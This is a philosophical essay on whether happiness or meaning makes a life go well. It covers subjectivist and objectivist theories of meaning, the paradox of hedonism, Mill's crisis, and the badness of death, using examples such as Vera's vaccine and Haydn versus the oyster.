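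The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt also ties meaning to attitudes, holding that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. This fits the fact that people find meaning in work that absorbs them, and that what they care about motivates them. But people can care about anything, even, in the philosopher Charles Taylor's example, having exactly 3,732 hairs on their head. If caring is enough, a man who keeps exactly 3,732 hairs, and cares about it as much as Einstein cared about physics, has a life as meaningful as Einstein's. People can also care about terrible things, and Metz lists Frankfurt among the philosophers willing to accept that even Hitler's life could have been meaningful.

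Some subjectivists require a more demanding attitude than desire, such as a judgement that one has good reason to value the activity for its own sake. But the gods could implant that judgement in Sisyphus as easily as a desire to roll stones. Others appeal to the attitudes of a whole community, but a whole community could also value a pointless activity, such as counting hairs.

*Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* (Evers, 2017) offers a more cautious defence, arguing that these counterexamples do not show that meaning requires objective value. We might, for instance, be judging the hair-counter by standards we accept, without supposing that they hold independently of everyone's attitudes. This position seems reasonable, but it gives up Frankfurt's claim that the hair-counter's own caring is enough.

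### Reason and the fundamental conditions of life

Objectivists hold that some activities are worth doing whatever anyone feels about them. Some objectivists tie meaning to creativity or virtue, and others to benefiting people. Metz, who has the most detailed theory, takes Mandela, Einstein and Picasso as examples of achievement in morality, inquiry and art, and asks what their lives had in common.

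Metz argues in *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning* that all three directed their reason at *fundamental* conditions of human existence, those responsible for much else about human life. Water illustrates the idea. Being H₂O explains most of its other properties, while being tasteless explains almost none of them. A condition can also be necessary without being fundamental. A firm may need both its janitor and its chief executive, but the chief executive's decisions explain far more about what happens there.

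Mandela fought apartheid, which degraded people's ability to make choices and live in communities. These abilities shape most of the rest of a human life, so his life would have mattered much less if he had devoted it to trimming the same people's toenails. Space and time explain a great deal about the world we live in, while the number of redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, explains very little. Picasso's *Guernica* is about war, and we could not understand much of human history without understanding war.

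The full theory, which Kershnar quotes, has several parts. A person's life is more meaningful the more that

- she uses her reason,
- in ways that orient rationality positively towards fundamental conditions of human existence, or negatively towards what threatens them,
- without violating certain moral constraints against degrading sacrifice,
- and with the bad periods of her life helping to bring about better ones near its end, so that her life makes a compelling and, ideally, original story.

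A person's life is less meaningful the more it is negatively oriented towards fundamental conditions, or the more it makes a bad story.

"Reason" here includes emotions that depend on judgement. The rationality may also be someone else's, so a teacher can gain meaning by getting students to think. Because of the moral constraints, a doctor who kills a patient with a cold and uses his organs to save five people gains little or no meaning from saving them.

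The philosopher Iddo Landau thinks the theory is better than its rivals, but he raises two problems for it. First, a student who struggles to understand relativity is directing her reason at space and time, but this does not give her life great meaning. Metz answers that great meaning requires an advance, and suggests that preventing a decline could count as one. Second, saving lives can be very meaningful, although staying alive seems merely necessary for human existence rather than fundamental to it. Vera's vaccine, for example, would save lives even if she had found it by trial and error and learned nothing general about viruses. Metz could say that disease, like war, has shaped human history. But if shaping history is enough to make a condition fundamental, it is hard to say which important conditions are *not* fundamental.

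The theory may also undervalue attachments to particular people. Kershnar describes a peasant woman in a Jewish village who accepts what her rabbi tells her and whose life is full of love, laughter and tradition. Her great-granddaughter is an influential Harvard philosopher and a superb violinist, but has a slightly strained relationship with her daughter and much less love in her life. Metz's theory implies that the philosopher's life is more meaningful, but Kershnar thinks the peasant's is. David Matheson makes a related objection in *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (ed. Morioka, 2015). He compares someone whose modest sacrifice slightly weakens an oppressive regime with someone whose large sacrifice completely corrects an injustice to one acquaintance. Only the first affects a general condition of human life, but it isn't obvious that her act has more value.

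### Loving what is worthy of love

Frankfurt's theory doesn't require an activity to be worth caring about, and a purely objective theory doesn't require the person to care about it. Wolf requires both, writing that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The person must also be able to do something about what she loves, such as creating, protecting or honouring it, rather than only admiring it from a distance.

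Wolf argues that the theory makes sense of the popular advice to find your passion and to be part of something larger than yourself. People who complain that their own lives lack meaning usually feel bored or empty, which suggests that passion matters. When they name other people whose lives were meaningful, they choose Gandhi or Einstein for what they did, and seldom ask how those lives felt. Love can also attach to something unworthy. A teenager may sign over his trust fund to a cult, or a woman may give up her career and friends for a man who does not deserve her. Frankfurt agrees with Wolf that love is essential to meaning, but rejects her requirement that its object be worthy.

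Some versions of Sisyphus show how the theories differ, if we assume that the temple is worth building.

| Sisyphus's life | Caring is enough | Worth is enough | Wolf's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones roll back, and he hates the work | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Stones roll back, and he loves the work | Meaningful | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Stones form a temple, and he doesn't care | Meaningless | Meaningful | Meaningless |
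| Stones form a temple, and he loves building it | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |

The third row is the hardest case for Wolf's theory. Metz thinks that if Mother Teresa had been bored by her charity work and felt no connection to it, her life would still have had some meaning, though pride in the work would have given it more. That seems right. If Vera had cared nothing for virology, it would be strange to say that discovering the vaccine added no meaning to her life. Wolf could keep most of her theory by saying that love greatly increases meaning but isn't required for it, just as some hybrid theories of well-being say that worth makes enjoyment more valuable but isn't required for enjoyment to have value.

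Metz also complains that "objective attractiveness" is too vague, and that we need another theory to identify what has it. Wolf admits that she can offer only very abstract advice about how to live. Hauskeller (2016), in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*, questions her idea that the value lies outside oneself. A cellist seems to love playing the cello rather than the cello itself, and playing is her own activity. This is a problem for how Wolf describes the object of love, but not for her claim that some objects deserve love more than others.

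### How the parts of a life fit together

Suppose Vera works for ten years on a vaccine that fails. In one version of her life, what she learns from the failure leads her to a vaccine that works. In another, she learns nothing from it and finds the working vaccine by an unrelated route. Both lives contain the same failure and the same success, but many people would find the first more meaningful. Narrative theorists, including Antti Kauppinen and David Velleman, explain this by the relations between the parts of a life, such as whether early misfortunes lead to later growth. The hedonic sum leaves out these relations, because reordering the hours of a life doesn't change it.

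Other patterns may matter too. In the film *Groundhog Day*, a man relives one day over and over and gradually learns to fill it with worthwhile things. Metz thinks that repeating even a very meaningful day for ever would make a less meaningful life than moving on.

A good story isn't enough to make a life meaningful. A swindler who learns from each failed fraud until he pulls off a magnificent one has a life whose parts build on each other well. It is also unclear which parts of a life belong in the story. Metz points out that a faithful account of anyone's life would spend about a third of its pages on sleep.

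Hasko von Kriegstein, another contributor to Morioka's collection, suggests that we don't need to treat a whole life as having a meaning of its own. Vera's years of failure may themselves be more meaningful because of what they led to. The extra meaning then comes from the pattern but belongs to those years. On this account, narrative supplements a theory of what makes activities worthwhile, roughly as it does in Metz's theory.

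### The view from far away

Even Vera's life looks tiny from far enough away. Thomas Nagel described how people can step back from their own concerns and see themselves from outside, as small creatures who live briefly in a vast universe. They cannot stop taking their lives seriously, but from the outside nothing about them seems to matter. Nagel called this conflict *absurd*. Metz observes that an absurd life need not be meaningless, since absurdity requires only a clash between the two points of view.

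David Benatar, a South African philosopher, is more pessimistic. He accepts that lives can have meaning from the perspective of a person, a society or even humanity. But he thinks they lack cosmic meaning, which he considers the greatest kind. He reasons that what someone does on one planet over seventy-five years or so has almost no effect on a universe that spans billions of years and billions of light years.

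Things often matter less on a larger scale. A scraped knee matters a great deal to a four-year-old and not at all to the same person at forty. But it isn't clear why we should judge significance by the largest scale. Nagel pointed out that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now. Landau denies that cosmic significance is a real source of meaning. Others think it would be good to have but that we have no reason to regret lacking it, just as someone might like to be able to fly without regretting that they can't.

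The argument has even less force against hedonism. A toothache is just as bad in an enormous universe as in a small one. What Vera did for the children is also just as valuable, because the size of the universe does not change how much their lives mattered to them and their parents.

The philosopher Quentin Smith argued that if every region of space has some positive value and space is infinite, the universe already contains infinite value. Adding any finite amount v makes no difference, since ∞ + v = ∞, so nobody can make the world better. One reply is that empty space has no value. Another is that if only the total mattered, treating a toothache would be pointless too. Meaning may instead come from being the source of something good, whether or not it raises the total.

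A deeper challenge is that there may be no objective values. J. L. Mackie argued that they would have to be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and others suspect that we evolved to believe in them because the belief was useful. This challenge threatens Metz's and Wolf's theories but not Frankfurt's. It also threatens the view that pleasure is good whatever people think about it, so hedonists cannot use it to dismiss meaning while keeping their own theory.

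Benatar has also argued that coming into existence always harms people, because the bad things in a life are real disadvantages compared with never existing, while the good things are not real advantages. Even if this argument against having children is sound, it doesn't follow that Vera's life was meaningless.

### Choosing between meaning and happiness

The usual view is that meaning, if it is real, is separate from well-being, which is how good a life is for the person who lives it. A person who dies to save strangers, for example, may have a very meaningful life but lose decades of well-being. Some philosophers instead think that meaning is part of well-being, and identify it with the objective part.

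Kershnar poses a dilemma for the usual view. If meaning is distinct from the goods on an objective list, it is hard to see what it is or why we should want it. If it is one of those goods, or a combination of them, a theory of meaning is just another theory of what is good for people. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, one reason Wolf gives for wanting meaning is that people who devote themselves only to their own fulfilment live as though their happiness were all that mattered, when each of them is one person among many. If this is why we should want meaning, the reason is not that it benefits us.

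But Wolf also presents meaning as something to want for the people we care about. If Darwall is right that a person's good is what those who care about her ought to want for her sake, this suggests that meaning is part of well-being. But meaning does not always pass this test. A mother may be proud that her son died saving strangers, but she would hardly have wanted it for *his* sake. Perhaps meaning usually benefits people, but not always by enough to make up for what they lose.

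Prudential hedonists can accept that meaning is valuable as long as they don't count it as part of well-being. They can say that Vera's life was bad for her but very meaningful. Axiological hedonists cannot accept that meaning is valuable, so they have to explain the value of Vera's life entirely by the suffering she prevented.

Consider Ruth at twenty-five, before she starts on the theorem. She could instead teach mathematics in a school, which she would enjoy. Her choice is simpler than Vera's because nobody else will benefit from the proof. Suppose that the proof would give her life more meaning, as it might on Wolf's theory if pure mathematics is worth loving and Ruth loves it. We could write the overall value of each life as

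C = H + λM,

where H is happiness, M is meaning and λ is how much a unit of meaning is worth in units of happiness.

Whether meaning is part of well-being affects what the total represents, but not the formula. If meaning is part of well-being, C measures how good each life would be for Ruth, and she would be imprudent to choose the life with the lower total. If meaning is separate, only H measures what is good for her. Choosing the theorem would then be a sacrifice, even if it were the better choice overall, and her friends could reasonably advise her against it for her own sake.

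The formula makes the choice look more exact than it is. Metz holds that each value contributes independently to making a life worth choosing, but Kershnar complains that Metz does not explain how to weigh them. Peter Baumann, also in Morioka's collection, argues that we can compare the meaning of different lives only roughly, and that trying to maximise meaning is a mistake. If he is right, there may be no correct value of λ for Ruth.

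She can still decide sensibly when one option is much better in one respect and only slightly worse in the other. Teaching mathematics well is also worth loving, so if she could love it, she would give up little meaning and gain forty years of enjoyment. In that case she should probably teach.

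## Can happiness itself be the purpose of a life?

If Ruth decides to teach, it will be largely because she would enjoy it. A hedonist might say that she has found the purpose of her life. This could mean that she should live for her own happiness, or for everyone's. It could also mean that the sense of having a purpose is one of the pleasures that make a life good, and that she needs no purpose beyond that feeling.

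### Living for one's own happiness

People who think constantly about how to be happy often don't seem very happy. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler tried to explain why. He distinguished "self-love", the general desire for one's own happiness, from desires for particular things such as food, honour or the good of a friend. He thought that without an appetite for food, we would enjoy a meal no more than swallowing a stone.

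1. Happiness consists in getting things that satisfy our particular desires.
2. Self-love is not one of these particular desires.
3. So someone who had no desire except self-love could not be happy at all.

Butler also made the milder claim that people can watch their own interests so closely that they miss enjoyments within their reach. He was defending benevolence, which many of his contemporaries thought opposed to self-interest. He argued that the desire to help a neighbour is no more opposed to self-interest than the desire for fame, since both desires aim at something outside oneself. The benevolent person enjoys success as much as the ambitious one does and, if both fail, at least has the satisfaction of having tried to do good.

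In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick thought that Butler had overstated his case. Many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell come to us without our first desiring them, and we can imagine someone who wanted only pleasures like these. He thought the difficulty arises mainly with active enjoyments. Before a game begins, an ordinary player wants the excitement of the contest and doesn't care about winning, but she won't get much excitement unless she comes to want to win. If she keeps her mind on her own enjoyment, she never gets fully caught up in the game. Sidgwick called this the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism": the desire for pleasure, if too dominant, defeats its own aim. A glutton's love of the pleasures of eating does not spoil his appetite, but Sidgwick wrote of the pleasures of creative work that "in order to get them, one must forget them".

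Some experiments support him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* describes one by the psychologist Jonathan Schooler and colleagues, who played people a melody that was neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. They told some listeners to try to feel happier while it played and the others only to listen. Iris Mauss and colleagues later used a similar method with a happy film clip. In these studies, people who tried to feel happier failed. But the experiments tested only trying to feel happier *during* an experience. Someone can book a holiday purely for pleasure and then not think about pleasure while she is swimming in the sea.

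### Why trying might backfire

Caring only about one aim usually helps a person achieve it. A student who cares only about good marks, for example, will usually get better marks than one who doesn't. Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, discusses two common explanations of why pleasure would be different. One is that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. They overestimate how much a higher income will help, underestimate how much a longer commute will hurt, and expect feelings to last far longer than they do. The other is that the greatest pleasures come from goods such as love and friendship, which may be out of reach for people who act only for their own pleasure, because they never act for a friend's sake.

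The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the second explanation as a case of the first, since a well-informed hedonist would know that friendship is pleasant and would cultivate it. But that knowledge is not enough to make anyone care about a particular person. As Sidgwick observed, we can encourage affection in ourselves but cannot produce it at will.

Dietz adds a third explanation, inspired by Butler, that does not depend on human weakness.

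1. People are pleased only if there is something that they want for its own sake and believe to be the case.
2. A strict hedonist wants nothing for its own sake except pleasure.
3. So she can be pleased only if she believes that she has had pleasure, is having it or will have it.
4. A rational person believes something only if she has evidence that it is true whether or not she comes to believe it.
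5. A strict hedonist who has never been pleased, and who understands her own mind, has no such evidence, because any pleasure she gets will depend on her already believing in it.
6. So she will never be pleased.

She is like a patient who knows that her pill is a placebo and will cure her only if she believes it will. If she is rational, knowing this stops her from believing that the pill will cure her, and so it doesn't work.

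The conclusion applies only to people who are rational, well informed and strictly hedonistic throughout their lives. Someone who had enjoyed things before becoming a hedonist could take some pleasure in remembering them. The argument's first step is also open to doubt, because on a felt-quality theory of pleasure, an experience can be pleasant without the person wanting or believing anything. Pleasant surprises may be another counterexample, since people enjoy things they had never thought of wanting. Dietz could answer that the desire need not come first, as someone who catches the scent of flowers may start wanting to smell it at that moment. But if she wants the scent for its own sake, she is no longer a strict hedonist. People acquire desires like this so easily that hardly anyone could stay in the position the argument describes.

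### A standard that is not an aim

Even if aiming at happiness backfires, happiness may still be what makes a life good. Sidgwick wrote that the end by which we judge whether conduct is right need not be the end "at which we consciously aim". He was defending universal happiness as a moral standard, but he said much the same about pursuing one's own happiness. He considered this pursuit "practically self-limiting" rather than self-defeating, since a sensible egoist will often avoid thinking about her own happiness to get more of it.

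Sidgwick thought that people who seek happiness can easily stop thinking about it and pursue other things for their own sake, because people often forget their original goals and come to treat the means as ends. He describes a man who finds his life dull and takes up some scientific or socially useful work just to have an occupation. The work is irksome at first, but with effort he comes to want the result, and then he enjoys the work too. Sidgwick made an exception for the special joy some people find in giving themselves up completely to God or to another person, which nobody can do while keeping their own happiness as the final standard. He thought this joy too rare to count for much.

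Distinguishing a standard from an aim is enough to defend prudential hedonism, which gives a standard for how well a life goes and does not tell people what to think about as they live it. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep will stay awake, but sleep is still the point of going to bed.

It is less clear that happiness could be what Ruth *lives for*. The insomniac has to forget about sleep for an hour, but Ruth would have to forget about her happiness for most of her working life. Suppose she stops enjoying teaching after ten years, but a struggling pupil still needs her help until the summer. If she would leave as soon as leaving made her happier, she has not really forgotten her happiness, and she may miss some of the pleasures of teaching as a result. If she would stay for the pupil's sake, she is living partly for the pupil. Happiness may still explain why teaching was a good choice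 for her, and she might ask herself every few years whether it still is, but in between, something else has to motivate her.

Sidgwick himself thought one's own happiness too narrow, brief and insecure to be a satisfactory supreme aim, even when it does not conflict with anyone else's.

### Living for everyone's happiness

Universal happiness has none of these defects. It includes the happiness of every sentient being, present and future, and Sidgwick thought it "satisfies our imagination by its vastness". He also thought, as Sinhababu does, that if my happiness is good, so is anyone else's, which would give Vera a reason to care about the children.

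Sidgwick had two main reasons for thinking that only happiness belonged in the aim. One was that common sense values knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. People complain about scientific research when it seems to do nobody any good, and its defenders answer that researchers enjoy it, or that the habit of inquiry tends to produce something useful in the end. Ruth did not enjoy her research, and her theorem has no use. That leaves only the appeal to useful habits, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the proof was worth having for its own sake.

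His other reason was practical. We sometimes have to choose between truth and beauty, or between either of them and relieving pain, and Sidgwick could find no common measure except happiness. He was looking for something like λ, the rate at which Ruth would exchange meaning for happiness, and he concluded that only happiness was ultimately good. This seems hasty, because several things could be good in themselves without a common measure, just as parents can love two children without a formula for dividing their time between them.

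### Meaning through doing good

If everyone's happiness is the purpose, perhaps a life has meaning through what it contributes to that happiness. Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, defends the general theory that a life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good. In *Must we pursue good causes to have meaningful lives?*, Danaher (2013) describes this meaning as proportional to the objective good for which the person is causally responsible. The theory doesn't specify what is good, so an axiological hedonist can measure meaning by the pleasure a person causes and the pain she prevents. Such a hedonist would still not count meaning as a further good beyond pleasure and the absence of pain.

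Smuts argues for his account partly by criticising Richard Taylor's kind of subjectivism. Suppose someone in the experience machine devotes her life to curing cancer. There are no patients in the machine, so she cures nobody. If fulfilment were all that mattered, her life could still be more meaningful than a real cancer researcher's, as long as she felt more fulfilled, which Smuts considers absurd.

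He also uses the machine to defend hedonism about well-being. Most people want their lives to have meaning as well as to go well for them. Achilles chose an early death and lasting glory over a long and happy life that nobody would remember. Similarly, people may refuse the machine because life inside it would be meaningless, not because they think they would be worse off. This plausibly explains why people turn the machine down, but it explains less well why many of the students in Weijers's experiment thought that reality would be best *for Boris*.

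Most controversially, Smuts's account does not require the person to intend the good, know about it, or be necessary for it to happen.

Suppose Hugo, who cleans Vera's laboratory, carelessly unplugs a freezer one night. The ruined samples behave oddly, and Vera investigates and finds her vaccine. Hugo moves away and never hears about it. On Smuts's account, if Hugo is a cause of the vaccine, his carelessness gave his life an enormous amount of meaning. Smuts could deny that Hugo is the right sort of cause. He says his account will need a restricted notion of causation, and that he would not count the act that led to his own conception as a cause of his stubbing his toe. But Hugo's mistake was neither distant nor trivial, since without it Vera would have had nothing to investigate. If Hugo learned the truth, he would have good reason to be glad he had unplugged the freezer, but it would be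 strange for him to be proud of it. His contribution seems to have been luck, and pride seems a better guide than gladness to whether a life has meaning.

A different problem arises when a person is replaceable. Suppose Vera's vaccine saves three million children, but another laboratory was close to finding it. We can credit her with all three million lives or only with those that would have been lost without her.

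| What would have happened without Vera | Lives her vaccine saves | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the vaccine | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| A rival finds it a month later, after 20,000 more deaths | 3,000,000 | 20,000 |
| A rival finds it on the same day | 3,000,000 | 0 |

The good cause account uses the middle column. Bramble, who also defends a consequentialist theory of meaning, holds instead that a life was meaningful as a whole if the world was better in some way because the person existed. Vera's life could therefore be meaningful even in the last row, since she may have made the world better in some other way, for instance by being a good colleague. Colin's kindness to his neighbours could be enough too. The condition is so easy to meet that it does little to distinguish lives that have a great deal of meaning.

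Smuts's answer seems better when we look back on Vera's life. It would be odd if a stranger in another country could take away most of the meaning of her work just by being about to find the same vaccine. But if Vera had known at the start that someone else would find it on the same day, she would have had a strong reason to work on a different disease. So the difference she can make matters when she is deciding what to do, even if it isn't the right measure of what she has done. A purpose has to guide decisions, so a person whose purpose is everyone's happiness should care where she is needed.

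In Morioka's collection, Metz rejects the theory that a life is meaningful only to the extent that it improves people's well-being in the long run. He thinks it also matters how someone does good, as in the case of a doctor who kills one patient to save five others. Wells (2015) replies in *Meaning in Consequences* that some consequentialist theories can accommodate Metz's criticisms by borrowing from consequentialist theories of morality. For instance, a consequentialist might count the killing itself among the bad things the doctor brings about. A hedonist can't do this as easily, because she can count only the pain the killing causes and the pleasure it prevents. If the patient dies painlessly and nobody finds out, the happiness of the five survivors will outweigh the happiness the patient loses.

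### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill tried living for everyone's happiness. He read Bentham at fifteen and decided to devote his life to reforming the world. His *Autobiography* describes how, at twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, felt that he had "nothing left to live for", and fell into a long depression.

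Mill's answer is weak evidence against the aim, because someone who is already depressed may expect no joy from anything. The reforms were also supposed to benefit everyone, so it is not clear why their value should depend on how he would feel about them. Vera's vaccine was worth finding even though it brought her little pleasure.

Dietz quotes the lesson Mill drew. Mill never stopped believing that happiness was the end of life, but he came to think that people reach it only by fixing their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or some art or pursuit. This is puzzling, because Mill had fixed his mind on the improvement of mankind before he broke down, and that unselfish aim had not protected him.

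Dietz's argument suggests one reason why happiness itself might not work as the purpose of a life. Suppose two people are so much in love that each wants only the other's pleasure. Each can be pleased only if they believe that the other has been or will be pleased. If both are rational and know this, neither has independent evidence of the other's pleasure, so neither is ever pleased. A more concrete version of the problem does not depend on Dietz's theory of pleasure. If Vera lives for the happiness of the children she saves, and they grow up to live only for the happiness of others, it is hard to see what any of them will be happy about. At least one person has to enjoy something other than people's happiness, such as swimming.

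Sidgwick held that universal happiness is the final standard, but that people would not be very happy if nobody cared about anything else. He thought that a fully happy life seems to require interests in things besides other people's happiness, so it is reasonable to pursue truth and beauty for their own sakes. When these pursuits conflicted, he wanted to choose between them by asking which produced more happiness.

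Mill also worried that the pleasures of life might no longer be pleasures if the reformers succeeded and nobody had to struggle any more. Wordsworth's poems helped him recover because they described a quiet enjoyment of nature that everyone could share and that did not depend on having a great evil left to fight.

Causing happiness would still be a sensible purpose once reform or technology had made everyone happy. Preventing suffering, by contrast, is an aim that people could in principle complete. Firefighters would have nothing to do in a town that never had fires, but nobody thinks the town should have a few for their sake. Its people could still cause plenty of happiness by singing, cooking for one another and bringing up children. Few of them would be irreplaceable, though, so if meaning depends on how much difference a person makes, their lives would have less of it than ours. That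 seems a reason to doubt that we should want as much meaning as possible.

### The feeling that life has meaning

A hedonist can also try to count meaning as part of happiness. People enjoy feeling that their lives matter, and suffer when they feel the opposite. Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist, thought that the desire for meaning was the main human motive. If this feeling is what people want, then meaning is one of the pleasures, and Ruth does not have to weigh it against happiness as a separate value.

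Laura King and colleagues reported in 2006 that people in a good mood tend to rate their lives as more meaningful, and that improving people's mood can raise those ratings. This is what we would expect if a sense of meaning were partly a good feeling. But a good mood may improve people's opinion of almost anything, so the effect doesn't show that meaning itself is a feeling.

Other research has found differences between happiness and meaning. In a survey of American adults that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 2013, people who found their lives meaningful also tended to be happy. But satisfying one's needs and wants was linked to happiness and had little to do with meaning. Worry, stress, and thinking about the past and future were linked to more meaning and less happiness. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives,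 while people in poor countries were more likely to feel that their lives had meaning, partly because they were more religious. Oishi and Erin Westgate have since argued that some people most want a "psychologically rich" life, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how they see things, rather than a happy or meaningful one.

These results make it unlikely that a sense of meaning is the same as feeling good. A hedonist can accept them, because pleasures may have different causes. Parents of small children, for example, may be tired and anxious and still take deep pleasure in feeling needed.

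However, correlations between people's reports cannot show what is valuable. Even if everyone who rated their life as happy also rated it as meaningful, and vice versa, happiness and meaning could still be different things, just as having a heart is different from having kidneys even if every animal with one has the other. The differences Baumeister found also do not show that meaning is good for its own sake, any more than Metz's contrasts between meaning and pleasure did.

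The reports also cannot show whether the people who made them were right. A survey would record the cult member's strong sense of meaning but not her mistake about her leader. If hedonism is true, that mistake does not make the feeling any less good for her while it lasts. If meaning depends on what people actually do, her life feels meaningful to her but is not. More interviews would not settle which view is correct.

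Even if believing in meaning makes people happier, that does not show whether the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a related argument, that people believe things other than pleasure are valuable because the belief increases pleasure. If so, hedonists would have a reason to be glad that most people hold this belief, but that would not show whether it is true.

This may be a problem for anyone who wants to live for the *feeling* of meaning. People usually get that feeling by believing that something else matters, such as their pupils, their children or God. If Ruth came to believe that teaching mattered only because it made her feel that her life mattered, she would probably start to lose the feeling. She could keep it more easily if she cared whether her pupils learned to enjoy mathematics, which is still a hedonic aim, though the pleasure would be theirs.

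## Is a longer life a better life?

If Ruth enjoys teaching, ten more years of it would seem to be good for her, and an early death would be bad because she would miss those years. Hedonists seem to have good reason to agree, since more good years contain more pleasure. But Epicurus, one of the most famous hedonists of the ancient world, disagreed, arguing in *Letter to Menoeceus* that "death is nothing to us".

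### Epicurus on death

Epicurus thought that good and evil require awareness, and that death is neither because it ends all awareness. He also raised the problem of the missing subject, which is that death has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. Neither argument applies to the process of dying, which can be painful, or to the grief of friends.

A hedonist can reject the argument from awareness. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan separates two principles that people often confuse. The narrow principle says that an event can be bad for a person only if she experiences it as bad. The wide principle, known as the experience requirement, says only that the event must affect her experience. Nobody experiences being dead, but death affects experience by ending it. Hedonists need only the wide principle. If Colin sleeps through a concert he would have loved, he feels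 nothing bad, but he has less pleasure than he could have had, which a hedonist counts as a loss.

Epicurus may have resisted this because he identified pleasure with freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the soul, and thought that someone who had reached this state had nothing further to look for. He also compared life with food, saying that the wise choose the most pleasant portion and not merely the largest. But when two meals are equally pleasant, a hungry person has a reason to take the larger one, so the comparison doesn't show that length is worth nothing.

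His other argument assumes that a person must exist when a misfortune occurs. McMahan tests this by imagining a man on holiday on a remote island. The man's life's work collapses at home on Friday, a shark kills him on Sunday, and the news arrives on Monday. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, it is hard to believe that it would not have been one at all had it happened just after the shark attack. Hedonists can't use this example, because the man feels nothing about the collapse either way.

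McMahan's fallback argument is that living on can be good for a person even if Epicurus is right that death is never bad for the one who dies. If you might have died five years ago but didn't, and you have enjoyed the years since, you are here to benefit from them. Epicurus could object that living on can be good only if the alternative would have been worse. McMahan answers that this holds when a person exists in both alternatives, but that we have no reason to extend it to cases where she exists in only one. Someone could therefore agree with Epicurus about death and still have a good reason to want more years.

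### What death takes away

Most philosophers who think that death can be bad for the person who dies explain this by what she loses. Thomas Nagel defended this *deprivation account* in an essay of 1970, and the philosopher Ben Bradley later combined it with hedonism. Luper (2009), in *Well-being and Death*, a review of Bradley's book of the same title, sets out the comparison it requires. In symbols,

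B = V(the life she would have had) − V(the life she had),

where B is how bad her death is for her and V is the value of a life for the person living it.

Suppose every year of Colin's life is worth 5 units, and a bus kills him at fifty when he would otherwise have lived to eighty. His actual life was worth 250 units and the longer one would have been worth 400, so dying at fifty was worse for him by 150 units. If illness would have made each of the last thirty years worth −1 instead, the longer life would have been worth only 220, and dying at fifty would have been better for him by 30 units.

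The sum is easy once we know what would have happened otherwise, but the result can seem strange. Suppose that Colin also had a weak artery in his brain, which would have killed him a week later. The bus then deprived him of only a week, or about 0.1 units, although dying at fifty still looks like a great misfortune. McMahan discusses cases like this, in which a second cause would have killed the person if the first had not. We can deal with this one by asking separately how much harm the bus did and how bad it was for Colin to die at fifty. The bus did him little harm, given the state of his artery, but dying at fifty, from whatever cause, was much worse for him than living to eighty would have been.

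### After death and before birth

If Colin's death is bad for him, we might expect it to be bad at some time. Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* lists the answers philosophers have given to when it is bad: before he dies, at the moment of death, afterwards, always, at some indefinite time, or at no time.

Bradley thinks Colin's death is bad for him afterwards, in the years between fifty and eighty, because he would have gained 5 units in each of those years and now gains none. This assumes that a dead person has a well-being level of zero. To defend that assumption, Bradley describes Kris, whom a falling anvil will either kill at once or leave in a coma for ten years before he dies. Kris could reasonably be indifferent between the two, and Bradley thinks this makes sense only if his well-being would be zero either way. Luper replies that having no level is different from having a level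 of zero, just as the number 5 has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. Kris can be indifferent simply because neither future contains anything good or bad for him.

Luper's objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the deprivation account. The figure of 150 comes from comparing two whole lives, so we don't have to assign it to a particular time. Bramble (2014) argues in *Whole-Life Welfarism* that death can make a person's life as a whole less good for her without being bad for her at any time. Similarly, an unfinished novel can be worse than the finished one would have been, even though no page of it is worse. Sušnik stays closer to Epicurus in *Death as a fact of life*, holding that death can be bad for a person's *life* but never for the person.

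Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, pointed out that nobody minds not having existed before birth, and asked why the time after death should be any worse. Nagel first answered that Colin could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that if a clinic had frozen an embryo for many years, the same person could have been born much earlier had the clinic thawed it sooner. The philosopher Frederik Kaufman replies that the earlier-born person would still have had different memories and a different character, so the person we care about would not have gained those years. But as Cyr points out, we think it bad for children to miss a good education, even though it would have changed their characters too.

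Fischer and Anthony Brueckner instead ask us to imagine waking up in hospital, where a nurse tells us that we either had an hour of intense drug-induced pleasure yesterday, which we have forgotten, or will have one tomorrow. We would hope that it was still to come. They think it is rational to care about future pleasures in a way that we don't care about past ones, and therefore to regret an early death but not a late birth.

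Cyr thinks this account best captures how people ordinarily think about death. But anyone who uses the hedonic sum should probably agree with Fred Feldman's suggestion that we regard a late birth as bad too. If Colin had been born ten years earlier and died on the same day, he would have gained 50 units, the same as if he had died ten years later. Our preference for future pleasures may explain why we don't mourn the earlier years, but on the simple sum it doesn't make them worth any less. We also have a practical reason to think more about death, because we can sometimes postpone it but can't change when we were born.

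### Haydn and the oyster

Adding up years would also let Porky overtake Colin if he lived long enough. Roger Crisp gave a starker example in a 1997 book on Mill, in a passage that BLTC Research reproduces. An angel offers a soul a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be cheerful, successful and popular and will die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like that of "floating very drunk in a warm bath". When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

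Suppose Haydn's life is worth 10 units a year, and the oyster's 0.1. Haydn's total is 77 × 10 = 770. The oyster reaches the same total after 770 ÷ 0.1 = 7,700 years, and from then on its life is better than his. Many people say they would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived.

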